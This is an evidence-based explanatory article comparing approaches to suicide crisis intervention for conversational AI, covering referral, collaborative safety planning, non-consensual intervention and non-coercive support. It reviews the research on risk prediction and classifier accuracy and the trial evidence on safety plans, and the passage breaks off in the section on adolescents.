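# Which approach to suicide crisis intervention should a conversational AI follow?

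## Suicidal crises and the people who bring them to a chatbot

Suicide crisis intervention is the help a person gets in the hours or days when they are thinking of ending their life. A helper listens, tries to learn how close the danger is, and works to keep the person safe until it eases. Crisis-line volunteers, nurses, doctors, police officers, relatives and friends have long done this work, and they disagree about how to do it. Many people in crisis now also write to general-purpose chatbots: programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer in ordinary language on almost any subject and which nobody designed as a mental health service. The companies behind these programs have to settle a question that human helpers have left open, and settle it for everyone who writes in. (Anyone who needs help now can call or text 988 in the United States, or ring Samaritans on 116 123 in the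 United Kingdom and Ireland.)

### Ideation, intent, attempt and self-injury

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan and intent. Intent is the degree to which the person means to act on these thoughts and die. Someone can have frequent, vivid ideation without any intent. A suicide attempt is a nonfatal act of self-harm done with at least some intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve emotional pain.

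*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have been suicidal. It treats self-injury and suicidality as distinct but discusses them together. The two often occur in the same person, past self-injury is among the stronger signs of later risk, and intent is hard to judge from a typed message. The distinction still matters for how a helper responds. In dialectical behaviour therapy, which has good evidence for treating both problems, a therapist responds to self-injury mainly by teaching other ways to bear the feeling behind it, and may add more intensive safety planning for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that treats every mention of self-injury as a suicidal emergency will often give the wrong kind of help.

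In a suicidal crisis, thoughts that someone has had at a low level for months can intensify quickly and lose much of their force within hours, though they sometimes return another night. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. Much of what helpers do relies on this pattern. If the worst of the danger is short, getting someone through an evening has value even when nothing else in their life has changed by morning. Means restriction, which puts time or distance between the person and whatever they might use to harm themselves, has value for the same reason. Because risk changes so fast, a "high risk" or "low risk" label quickly becomes outdated, and it is also hard to predict who will make an attempt.

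### How many people write to chatbots about suicide

The main figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which describes changes to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". About 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

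OpenAI gave only a share of weekly users, 0.15%. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million, the number in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same share to 900 million users and arrived at 1.35 million. On 3 December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, which would make 1.8 million people a week. The rise from 1.2 to 1.8 million reflects only growth in users. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15%, so whether the share has changed is unknown.

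OpenAI's headcounts are uncertain. The company warned that they might change materially, because such cases are so rare that a small change in measurement can shift the result considerably. Its detection system also accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, which can inflate the count. But the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, which lowers the count by excluding users who passively wish to be dead or only hint at a plan. It also excludes everyone who uses a different chatbot. Even if the true share were half of OpenAI's estimate, it would have meant 600,000 people a week in late 2025.

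### Why they choose a chatbot

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Each participant described the occasion they remembered best. The researchers defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. They recruited the participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates.

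Among the respondents, 33% feared that other people would judge them, 32% had no professional or peer they could reach at that moment (though some of these had a regular therapist), and 26% did not want to burden anyone. In the written accounts, one respondent had no support except a boyfriend, and the trouble was with him. Another had not come out to family or friends and lived among people hostile to gay people. Another found that ChatGPT took the least effort. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, likewise told NPR that people feel they are a burden, and that a chatbot is free, available at all hours and does not judge them.

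During the conversation, 44% vented and 19% asked for advice. Afterwards, 60% took what Ajmani and colleagues count as a positive step: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a crisis line, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one, and one respondent said they grew frustrated at being told to call. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should make the person readier to turn to another human being while calming any move toward self-harm.

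It is doubtful how much of this applies to suicidal crises, since only four of the 53 respondents (8%) described themselves as in active suicidal ideation when they turned to the chatbot. The most common trigger was relationship trouble. Recruitment favoured people who use and like chatbots, and 79% said they were satisfied. There was no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how many would have called a friend without the chatbot. Half of the ten authors worked at Microsoft, which sells its own chatbot. The survey is reasonable evidence about why people turn to chatbots, but weak evidence that chatbots lead people to help. It is equally weak evidence that referral to a crisis line fails, since more than half the respondents had never tried one.

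A clinician told Ajmani and colleagues in an interview that people often contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time. This applies well beyond the study's sample. All of the established approaches try to strengthen the impulse to get help, but they differ in how they do it.

### Four approaches and where they came from

Referral means directing the person to another source of help, such as a crisis line or a doctor, though they are free to ignore the referral. Crisis lines go back to Samaritans, which the London vicar Chad Varah started in 1953. Referring people to them spread with gatekeeper training, which teaches non-clinicians to notice suicidal thoughts in others, ask about them and connect the person to help.

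In collaborative safety planning, a helper and the person at risk together write a short safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. The American psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the standard version in the 2000s for settings such as emergency departments, where staff may see a patient only once.

Non-consensual intervention means bringing in a relative, the police or an ambulance against the person's will or without their knowledge. Crisis lines that do this often call it active rescue. The practice comes from emergency psychiatry, where the law in many countries lets doctors detain someone they believe to be in danger.

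In the non-coercive approach, by contrast, the helper promises never to force treatment or call in others without the person's agreement. The approach developed in peer-run groups whose members had been suicidal, and many had been through forced treatment. These include the Alternatives to Suicide groups, which began in Massachusetts in the late 2000s.

Referral and safety planning are easy to combine. Counsellors on crisis lines make safety plans with callers, and a safety plan normally includes a crisis line. A helper can't combine non-consensual intervention with the non-coercive approach, because a promise never to call anyone is meaningless if the helper sometimes does. Supporters of these two approaches disagree partly about who will disclose suicidal thoughts at all. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid crisis lines, or keep their suicidal thoughts to themselves, because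 they fear the police or an involuntary hospital stay.

### The model, the product and the policy

Whereas a human helper carries out one of these approaches in person, a chatbot's developer has to build it. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish three layers where this happens.

The innermost is the trained model, which writes the replies. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described two ways it shapes those replies. One is the system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model in training for replies the company considers appropriate, using people's recorded preferences and material the company generates itself.

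The product around the model includes the app, its buttons and warnings, and other software that runs beside the chat. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small separate AI system, to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to crisis lines in their country. The banner can also lead to a digital safety plan, according to an Anthropic help page. OpenAI's product changes include moving sensitive conversations to safer models. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes another change, notifications to parents about dangerous chats, which OpenAI announced for teenagers' accounts in August 2026.

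Because suicidal planning is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,500 of a million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is the share OpenAI reports. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented for this example) will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about one flag in eight is right. These mistakes hardly matter if a flag only shows a banner, which users can ignore if they don't need it, but they would matter very much if each flag sent the police.

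Company policy is the outermost layer and the one users see least. It determines which conversations a human reviewer reads, how long the company keeps them, how old a user must be, and whether staff may contact a relative or the emergency services. Some of it is public. Under Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm, the banner should also appear when a user asks how to help somebody else or writes fiction centred on the subject.

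The four approaches need different layers. Safety planning takes conversation, so it depends mostly on the model, although a form in the app can handle part of it. Referral can come from the model, a banner or both. Non-consensual intervention requires a policy and usually staff to carry it out. The non-coercive approach is the easiest to get wrong, because one layer can break a promise made in another. For example, the model can tell a user that nobody else will hear of the conversation when a classifier has already passed it to a reviewer. When other businesses build products on the large companies' models, those products keep what the developer trained into the model but may lack the banner and the reviewers.

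### What a chatbot lacks and what it offers

A chatbot has less information about the person than a counsellor does. It generally has no address for the user and no verified name or age. An internet connection usually reveals the country, which is enough to pick a crisis line but not to direct an ambulance. The chatbot also tends to lack the person's history, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that earlier suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable signs of future risk. The gap is smaller with a crisis-line volunteer, who may also be talking to an anonymous caller, but the volunteer can hear the caller's voice and ask a supervisor to listen in.

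A larger difference is that clinicians have a duty of care, a legal responsibility to act with reasonable skill for the patient's safety, and the law limits when they may or must break confidentiality. No settled equivalent governs a general-purpose chatbot. Normally, nobody follows up with the user either. A clinic can call the next day to check on a patient, whereas a chatbot usually waits for the user to come back. If the user never does, the company has no way of knowing whether they are safe.

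A chatbot, however, is available at three in the morning without a queue. It does not tire or need to hang up for the next caller, and its basic version is free. Ajmani and colleagues add that their respondents valued talking to a machine, and one wanted to talk to something that could not be burdened by what it heard. People may therefore tell a chatbot things they have told no one else, which gives it a chance to help that a counsellor may never get.

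They also confide in it because the exchange feels private, but that feeling is only partly justified. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to those of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that users often cannot tell how long a company will keep their messages or whether it will use them for training.

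## What can be known about a person's risk of suicide

Much of the disagreement between the approaches depends on how well anyone can tell who is in danger. A helper who sends an ambulance against someone's will is predicting that the person would otherwise attempt suicide soon. Giving out a crisis-line number or making a safety plan requires no such prediction, because neither does much harm if the person turns out not to need it. Supporters of the non-coercive approach often object to any forecasting, because forced treatment tends to start with a "high risk" label.

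### How clinicians grade risk

Saltz and Leibowicz single out the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale among the tools that clinicians use to structure this judgement. Its questions about ideation cover five levels of increasing severity: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts about how to do it, some intention of acting, and a detailed plan with intent. Further questions cover behaviour, including preparations, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and attempts that the person carried out and survived. Many hospitals use a six-question version and sort the answers into low, moderate and high risk. Current intent or recent suicidal behaviour usually places a patient at high risk.

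The answers describe how the person is now. Assigning the person to a risk band adds a prediction, which is the part that critics of risk assessment reject.

Clinicians also consider circumstances such as isolation, legal trouble, past trauma and access to means. They listen for signs that a person feels like a burden or feels they don't belong anywhere. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, these two feelings together can produce a desire to die. Listening for them can help identify someone at risk who never mentions suicide, but they are of little use for predicting suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), a review of research on prediction, reports that meta-analyses support the theory but find only small effects.

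### What asking does to the person asked

According to Teismann and colleagues, 50 to 60% of people who have suicidal thoughts never disclose them. The obvious way to find out is to ask, but many people fear that the question could plant the idea. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a study of staff who care for cancer patients, one participant rejected this belief on a questionnaire but then admitted in an interview to having the same worry. In a 2015 survey, 65% of ethics committee members were similarly concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

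But talking about suicide often reduced distress and suicidal thoughts in studies reviewed by *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, which also reports that survey. In one small study, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said they did not find the subject distressing. NHS England's April 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, also advises that discussing suicide openly does not plant the idea and often brings relief.

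A question about suicide can be safe on average and still upset some people. In interviews for *Women’s awareness of perinatal mental health conditions* in two regions of India, a minority of women thought such questions could cause distress at a sensitive time, while others thought them important. Wording also matters, and NHS England warns against leading questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" and against asking people whether they can keep themselves safe, which puts the responsibility on them. It prefers an open question about what is on the person's mind.

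Most of this evidence comes from clinicians and researchers, who could respond if someone reacted badly. A chatbot's question is probably no more likely than theirs to give someone the idea of suicide, but the chatbot has to handle the answer well. Asking should also improve detection. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested software that uses people's written answers to estimate how much support they need. Adding an explicit question about suicidality made the software significantly more accurate, because the version without it had missed much of this information. The gain may be somewhat inflated, since the therapists whose ratings were the benchmark had just assessed the same people for suicidality.

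### Fifty years of attempts at prediction

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from five decades that followed people over time to see who would become suicidal, attempt suicide or die by suicide. No category of risk factor predicted any of these outcomes much better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. Past attempts and self-injury may be the most reliable signs available, but they are still weak predictors.

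The studies mostly tested one factor at a time, whereas a clinician combines many. Combined factors can identify groups with a higher suicide rate, but they are a poor guide to whether an individual will die by suicide. Teismann and colleagues describe a 2016 meta-analysis of 37 studies that used at least two variables to identify psychiatric patients at high risk. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the others. However, about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had not been in the high-risk group. Clinicians' own predictions were no better; in another meta-analysis, clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later injured themselves as not at risk.

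Clinicians usually intervene when they think a patient is in danger, so some of the patients counted as false alarms may have survived because they were treated. This could make prediction look less accurate than it is, but it can't explain the deaths among patients rated low risk.

Suicidal thoughts are only a weak sign of later suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites two meta-analyses, of psychiatric inpatients and of recently discharged patients, in which those with suicidal thoughts had less than three times the odds of dying by suicide of those without them. Outside hospital, the difference can be larger, but suicidal thoughts still predict little. Teismann and colleagues describe a study of more than 80,000 people who filled in a depression questionnaire. Of those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day, 99.7% did not die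 by suicide during the study, although they were ten times as likely to do so as those who reported none.

Franklin and colleagues recommended a move to machine learning, which can weigh thousands of factors and their interactions. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such algorithms, covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of people, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide (their sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 95% of those who did not (their specificity). On average in these studies, 0.7% of people died by suicide in a year, and at that rate about 6% of the flags would be right. Some published algorithms look far better because researchers tested them on known cases and chosen controls, a design that exaggerates accuracy. Spittal and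 colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

They also calculated how the same algorithm would perform for different outcomes and populations. A test's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, and multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The algorithms had ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. Among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year. If an algorithm with a ratio of 10 predicted this, 66% of its flags would be right. Because suicide is rarer, only 17% of flags would be right for suicide among the same patients, and 0.1% for suicide in the general population. A chatbot's users are much closer to the general population than to patients leaving hospital.

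Predicting suicide over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, who are among the people at highest risk. A typical assessment would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, about 660 over a week, and about 4,600 over a single day. The one-day figure is rough, but a helper deciding whether to send someone to check on a person tonight needs a one-day prediction.

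A chatbot company has a person's own words, sometimes from the night of the crisis, which most of these researchers lacked. Those words might improve prediction, but the rarity of suicide would still limit it. Partnership on AI published *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* after the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer. The report lists detecting suicidal messages and grading a user's risk as separate challenges, and describes the predictive power of any assessment as low. Researchers have also tested chatbots' risk judgements, usually against those of clinicians, but a chatbot that matched the clinicians perfectly would predict suicide no better than they do.

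### The guidelines against risk scores, and the reply

*Self-harm* (NG225, 2022), a guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells clinicians not to use risk scales, or bands of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Instead, they should work out what the person needs and how to support their safety. Mental health professionals should also prepare a risk formulation, an account of how the person's difficulties, strengths and circumstances fit together.

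The same guideline has advice for people outside health care, such as teachers, whose position is closer to a chatbot's, and following it doesn't require a risk score. When someone has self-harmed, these people should find out how distressed the person is and whether there is immediate concern about their safety, seek professional advice, and make sure the person knows where to get help.

NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the committee's reasons. The committee members knew that the tools predicted poorly. In their experience, some services also withheld treatment from people who did not score high enough, and a fixed label could lead staff to miss when someone got worse. NHS England's 2025 guidance extends the advice from people who have self-harmed to everyone in mental health care.

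NHS England argues that risk assessment tools don't work, partly because staff had rated 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide as at low or no risk when they last saw them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if staff rate nearly all their patients as low risk, most deaths can come from that group even when each of its members is safer than a patient rated high. But since so many of the patients who died had been rated low or no risk, a low rating is no reason to send someone away without help.

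Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, think NICE went too far. They object that its review included only two studies, both of which compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm. Neither compared using a risk tool with not using one. NICE acknowledged that the studies did not meet its inclusion criteria and that it had relied mostly on the committee's experience, but it saw no need to recommend further research. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that services might use a score to refuse care, but point out that clinicians without scores also refuse care and that nobody has measured which happens more. They also oppose introducing tools before they have been properly tested.

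Guidance in the United States is mixed. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the 2024 guideline for military and veterans' health care treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care, but leaves open whether prediction models reduce suicides. Spittal and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, a US standards body, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts, but that the US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen for suicide risk.

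The best argument for sorting patients by risk is that intensive help is scarce. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation found that follow-up contact could be cost-effective even if the test used to choose whom to contact caught only 17% of cases, provided its specificity was 95%. Spittal and colleagues reply that a high cut-off excludes most of the people who will harm themselves from that help, and that services could offer existing effective treatments without sorting patients first.

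Both sides have a stake in the answer. Fazel helped to develop a set of related prediction tools, while Keith Hawton and Nav Kapur, whose work underlies NHS England's guidance, co-wrote the Spittal paper. The two sides agree more about how accurate predictions are than about how they should be used. A poor prediction may be good enough for deciding whom to telephone next week, since an unnecessary call does little harm, but it is a much weaker basis for refusing treatment or taking away someone's liberty.

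Teismann and colleagues describe ways to make such decisions without predicting suicide. One is responding to the severity of what the person reports now, as a doctor treats chest pain as serious before knowing whether it will prove fatal. A chatbot can do this fairly well, because people can type how often they have suicidal thoughts and whether they have a plan. But most people in severe crisis will not die by suicide soon, so severity alone is still a weak justification for compulsion. Another proposal allows compulsion only when a person can't understand and weigh a decision about their own safety, or can't make one. Clinicians find this hard to judge when face to face with a suicidal patient, and it would be harder for a chatbot.

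### Detecting thoughts and predicting acts

A company can try to judge whether a user is expressing suicidal thoughts or plans (detection) and whether the user will act on them (prediction). A careful reader can often check the first judgement against the conversation, but nobody can check the second at the time.

Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are right in either case. Multiply the test's sensitivity by the prevalence to get the correct flags. Multiply the false-alarm rate by the share of people who are not cases to get the wrong ones. The answer is the correct flags divided by all flags:

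share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numbers below are illustrative, except for OpenAI's 0.15%. The detection column reuses the earlier classifier example, with sensitivity raised from 90% to 95%.

| | Detection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000,000 users in a week | 10,000 people who have expressed suicidal thoughts |
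| True cases | 1,500 (0.15%) | 100 who will act (1%) |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99% | 80% |
| Correct flags | 1,425 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 1,980 |
| Missed cases | 75 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12.5%, or one in eight | 3.9%, or one in 26 |

Better technology could greatly improve detection. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 1,000 and make 59% of flags correct. Catching more true cases would barely change that share, because the false alarms come from the large number of users who are not suicidal.

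The invented figures probably overstate how well a test can predict suicide. Spittal and colleagues found a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. At those rates, one in 12 "high risk" labels would be correct, but the test would miss 55 of the 100 people who will act.

Showing a banner with crisis-line numbers requires only detection, and false alarms do little harm, though a banner that keeps coming back can irritate people. The missed cases matter more. The classifier misses 75 planners in every million users, as well as everyone who has typed nothing it could detect. The model therefore has to respond well even when no banner has appeared, including by asking about suicide.

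Human review is more intrusive, because for every person the classifier correctly flags, a stranger also reads the private messages of about seven people flagged by mistake. At ChatGPT's reported 1.2 billion weekly users, this classifier would flag about 13.7 million people a week. Checking them at five minutes each would occupy more than 28,000 full-time reviewers, so a company would have to set a much stricter threshold or review only the most severe messages. Reviewers could correct many detection errors, for instance by recognising that a user is writing a novel, but they could not correct prediction errors in the same way, since experienced clinicians who have met the patient also predict poorly.

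Calling the police because someone has been labelled "high risk" relies on a prediction that the person will act. Even if reviewers had first removed every detection error, 25 of every 26 calls would be about someone who was not going to act, and a police visit can itself do harm. One in five of the people who were going to act would get no visit. If the company skipped the reviewers and applied the second test directly to all 11,410 people flagged by the first, only about one "high risk" label in 200 would be right, assuming that only the true planners among them could go on to act.

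When someone writes that a suicide attempt is already under way, the helper has to establish whether the message is true and where the person is, rather than forecast what they will do. NHS England opposes risk bands, but it tells practitioners that an immediate risk to life overrides confidentiality. A company could likewise call the emergency services only when a message describes a present emergency. A reviewer could still misread such a message, but could check it by asking the user what is happening.

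## Collaborative safety planning

Safety planning doesn't depend on predicting who will attempt suicide, so a helper can offer a plan to anyone with suicidal thoughts. Stanley and Brown's version is now routine in many emergency departments, psychiatric wards and crisis lines, and most of the research has studied their plan or ones closely based on it.

### The six steps

The first step of the plan lists the person's warning signs, meaning the thoughts, moods or habits that come at the start of a crisis. These have to be specific, because the person won't use the plan if they don't notice a crisis coming. The second step lists things the person can do alone to take their mind off suicide. The third lists people and places that offer distraction, such as a busy café. The person need not mention suicide to anyone at this step. The fourth lists friends or relatives they could tell about the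 crisis and ask for help. The fifth gives contact details for professionals, crisis lines and emergency services. In the sixth, the helper and the person plan means restriction in practical detail, including who will help and when.

The plan's second through fifth steps rely increasingly on other people. Coping alone comes first because the person can do it at any hour, and because getting through an urge unaided shows them that it passes. If coping alone fails, they go on to the next step. They can also skip steps, and someone about to act should go straight to a crisis line or emergency services.

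Means restriction is the last step on the written plan, although it works only if the person does it before the next crisis. Stanley and Brown reasoned that people discuss it more readily once they have other ways of coping. The order can change, however. Both of them worked on a computerised plan that moved means restriction to the front, because hospital patients need to make their homes safer as soon as they leave (Boudreaux, Brown and colleagues, 2017, *Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide*).

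An invented plan for a man who lives alone might read:

1. **Warning signs.** I stop answering Anna's messages. I lie awake adding up what I owe.
2. **On my own.** Put the radio on and cook something that takes an hour. Walk the dog.
3. **Company and places.** The café by the library. Ring Tom about the football.
4. **People I can tell.** My sister Anna. She knows about last winter.
5. **Professionals.** My GP. Samaritans on 116 123, at any hour. 999 if I think I am about to act.
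6. **Making home safer.** Anna is coming tonight to collect what we talked about, and will keep it at her flat.

The last line doesn't name an object, but he and his helper both know what it means. A chatbot can word it the same way, so a rule against naming methods, such as Claude's, doesn't have to stop it from covering this step.

Much of the plan's value probably comes from the questions the helper asks while making it, such as whether he would really ring Anna at two in the morning. If she works nights, he needs a second contact. In *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, O'Connor, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies in which 243 people described making or using these plans. Participants generally found planning helpful, and more so when the clinician worked with the patient as a partner and involved someone close to them. However, 95 of the 103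 adult patients were military veterans, and O'Connor and colleagues call for more research on how people use a plan in acute distress.

### Contracts and longer treatments

Safety plans have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promises a clinician not to attempt suicide and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, an article about patients leaving psychiatric hospital, reports no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour. They may even do harm, because patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. In an interview for HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*, Stanley objected that only the patient gives anything in such a contract. A chatbot that asks a user to promise to stay safe tonight is asking for a no-suicide contract.

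Craig Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned 97 US soldiers to a contract or to one of two versions of a crisis response plan, which is similar to a safety plan. A smaller share of the soldiers with a plan attempted suicide in the next six months. But the trial was very small, and when *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) calculated the effect of each version separately, both results could have been due to chance.

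The American psychologist David Jobes developed the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS), a longer treatment. Clinician and patient sit side by side and fill in a form on which the patient rates their psychological pain, hopelessness and self-hate, among other things. Together they identify the problems that most make the patient want to die, which Jobes calls drivers, and work on them over several weeks. They also write a crisis plan, much like a safety plan. They return to the form at each session until the patient has kept suicidal thoughts under control for several sessions in a row. Trials have found that CAMS reduces suicidal thoughts, but its effect on attempts is less certain.

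The invented plan above might keep the man safe tonight, but it won't resolve his debt. In CAMS, he and his clinician might identify the debt as one of the drivers of his suicidal thoughts. A chatbot could also ask about drivers, and even help him write to a creditor, but it can't provide weeks of treatment with a clinician who is responsible for him.

### The evidence in adults

In the best-known study, from 2018, Stanley, Brown and colleagues compared patients at nine emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. At some of these hospitals, 1,186 patients made a safety plan and received follow-up calls, while 454 patients at the others had usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the first group and 5.29% of the second showed suicidal behaviour. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* notes that the first group was also about twice as likely to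 attend an outpatient mental health appointment.

The difference in suicidal behaviour was 2.26 percentage points. If the intervention caused that difference, one fewer patient would show suicidal behaviour for about every 44 who made a plan and received the calls (the number needed to treat). But the researchers compared hospitals and did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The calls, rather than the plan, may also account for much of the difference. The study excluded patients who were admitted to hospital, who were probably in the greatest danger.

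A newer trial removes the first of these doubts. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people in two US jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent in the past month. They followed the 655 who returned to the community. Both groups had standard care plus a year of monitoring and emergency referral. One group also made a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who aimed to phone them at least four times after their release. The researchers counted attempts, preparation for an attempt, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths by suicide as suicide events. The planning group had 1.82 events per person per year, 42% fewer than the 3.11 in the other group, and 55% fewer attempts.

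But the plan hardly changed how many people had any event, since 45.3% of the planning group had none, compared with 46.6% of the others. The benefit was among people with repeated crises. Under standard care, 27 people had ten or more events, compared with 12 in the planning group. Why the plan helped them is unclear. Weinstock and colleagues tested whether it had led to more treatment, better problem-solving or a stronger sense of belonging, but together these explained only about 10% of the effect.

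Two large American projects tested safety planning as part of wider changes to emergency departments. In the first, ED-SAFE, eight hospitals went through three phases: usual care, then screening of all patients for suicide risk, then screening plus a safety plan and phone calls over the following year. Brown University (2017), whose psychologist Ivan Miller led the study, reported that among nearly 1,400 patients, the relative risk of an attempt was 20% lower with the full package than with usual care. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, gives the absolute reduction as 5 percentage points and notes that screening alone did not reduce attempts.

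Because ED-SAFE was a before-and-after comparison, other changes between its phases may have affected the result. Nuij and colleagues also estimate its effect as a 20% reduction, but their margin of error just includes no effect. ED-SAFE 2 had a stronger design, in which eight departments started the changes at different times, in random order. According to NIMH's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*, researchers examined almost 7,000 medical records for signs that patients had needed care for suicidal thoughts or an attempt, or had died by suicide, within six months. These outcomes were 30% less likely once the departments had established the changes than before they began. But staff had reorganised their whole way of caring for suicidal patients, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the plans.

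Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of 3,536 adults, including ED-SAFE and the 2018 veterans' study. People who made a safety plan had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour than those who did not. The number needed to treat was 16, compared with 44 in the veterans' study, because patients across the six studies were at higher risk to begin with (almost 14% of the comparison patients showed suicidal behaviour). The plans had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts, but only three studies, with 283 people, measured them.

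The 43% figure is probably too high. Nuij and colleagues rated four of the six studies at high risk of bias and found signs that some unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the effect to 29%, which would raise the number needed to treat from 16 to about 25.

The number would be far higher for chatbot users, since most are at much lower risk than emergency department patients. Suppose that 1% of the users who made a plan would otherwise attempt suicide in the following months, and that the plan worked as well as a clinician's. A 29% reduction would then mean one fewer person attempting suicide for every 345 plans. That would still be worth a few minutes of each user's time, especially when a million or more people a week write to one chatbot about planning suicide. But it is a large assumption that a plan made with a chatbot would work as well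 as one made with a clinician.

Almost all of these patients had a clinician's attention as well as a plan, and the attention may matter more. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomised trials of brief support for adults who had attempted suicide, including short therapies, phone calls, letters and safety plans. Those who received support were 28% less likely to attempt suicide again over about ten months, according to Rosenfluh's *Suizidrisiko Ein einziges Gespraech kann den Unterschied machen* (2026). In The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, the researcher Laura Hemming points out that nobody knows whether people are helped by the content of this support or by knowing that somebody remembers them. She gives the example of the psychiatrist Jerome Motto, who in the 1970s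 sent former patients short letters that asked for nothing in return. Those who received them were less likely to die by suicide. The content may still matter, because Homan and colleagues found the clearest benefit for short therapies.

It may also help to begin by asking the person what happened in their suicidal crisis. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment* (2025) pooled 23 randomised trials of cognitive behavioural treatments. Treatments that included the patient's own account of the crisis reduced attempts, by 32% according to HMP Global Learning Network, while the others showed no clear effect. The trials did not randomly assign patients to give this account or not, so the treatments may have differed in other ways. But clinicians normally start a safety plan by asking about the last crisis, and a form that opens with a box for warning signs leaves this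 out.

### Children and adolescents

The results for young people are much less encouraging. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten studies with about 1,000 participants, whose average age was 15. The researchers could pool data from five of the studies. Safety planning was not associated with any reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour, attempts or returns to hospital.

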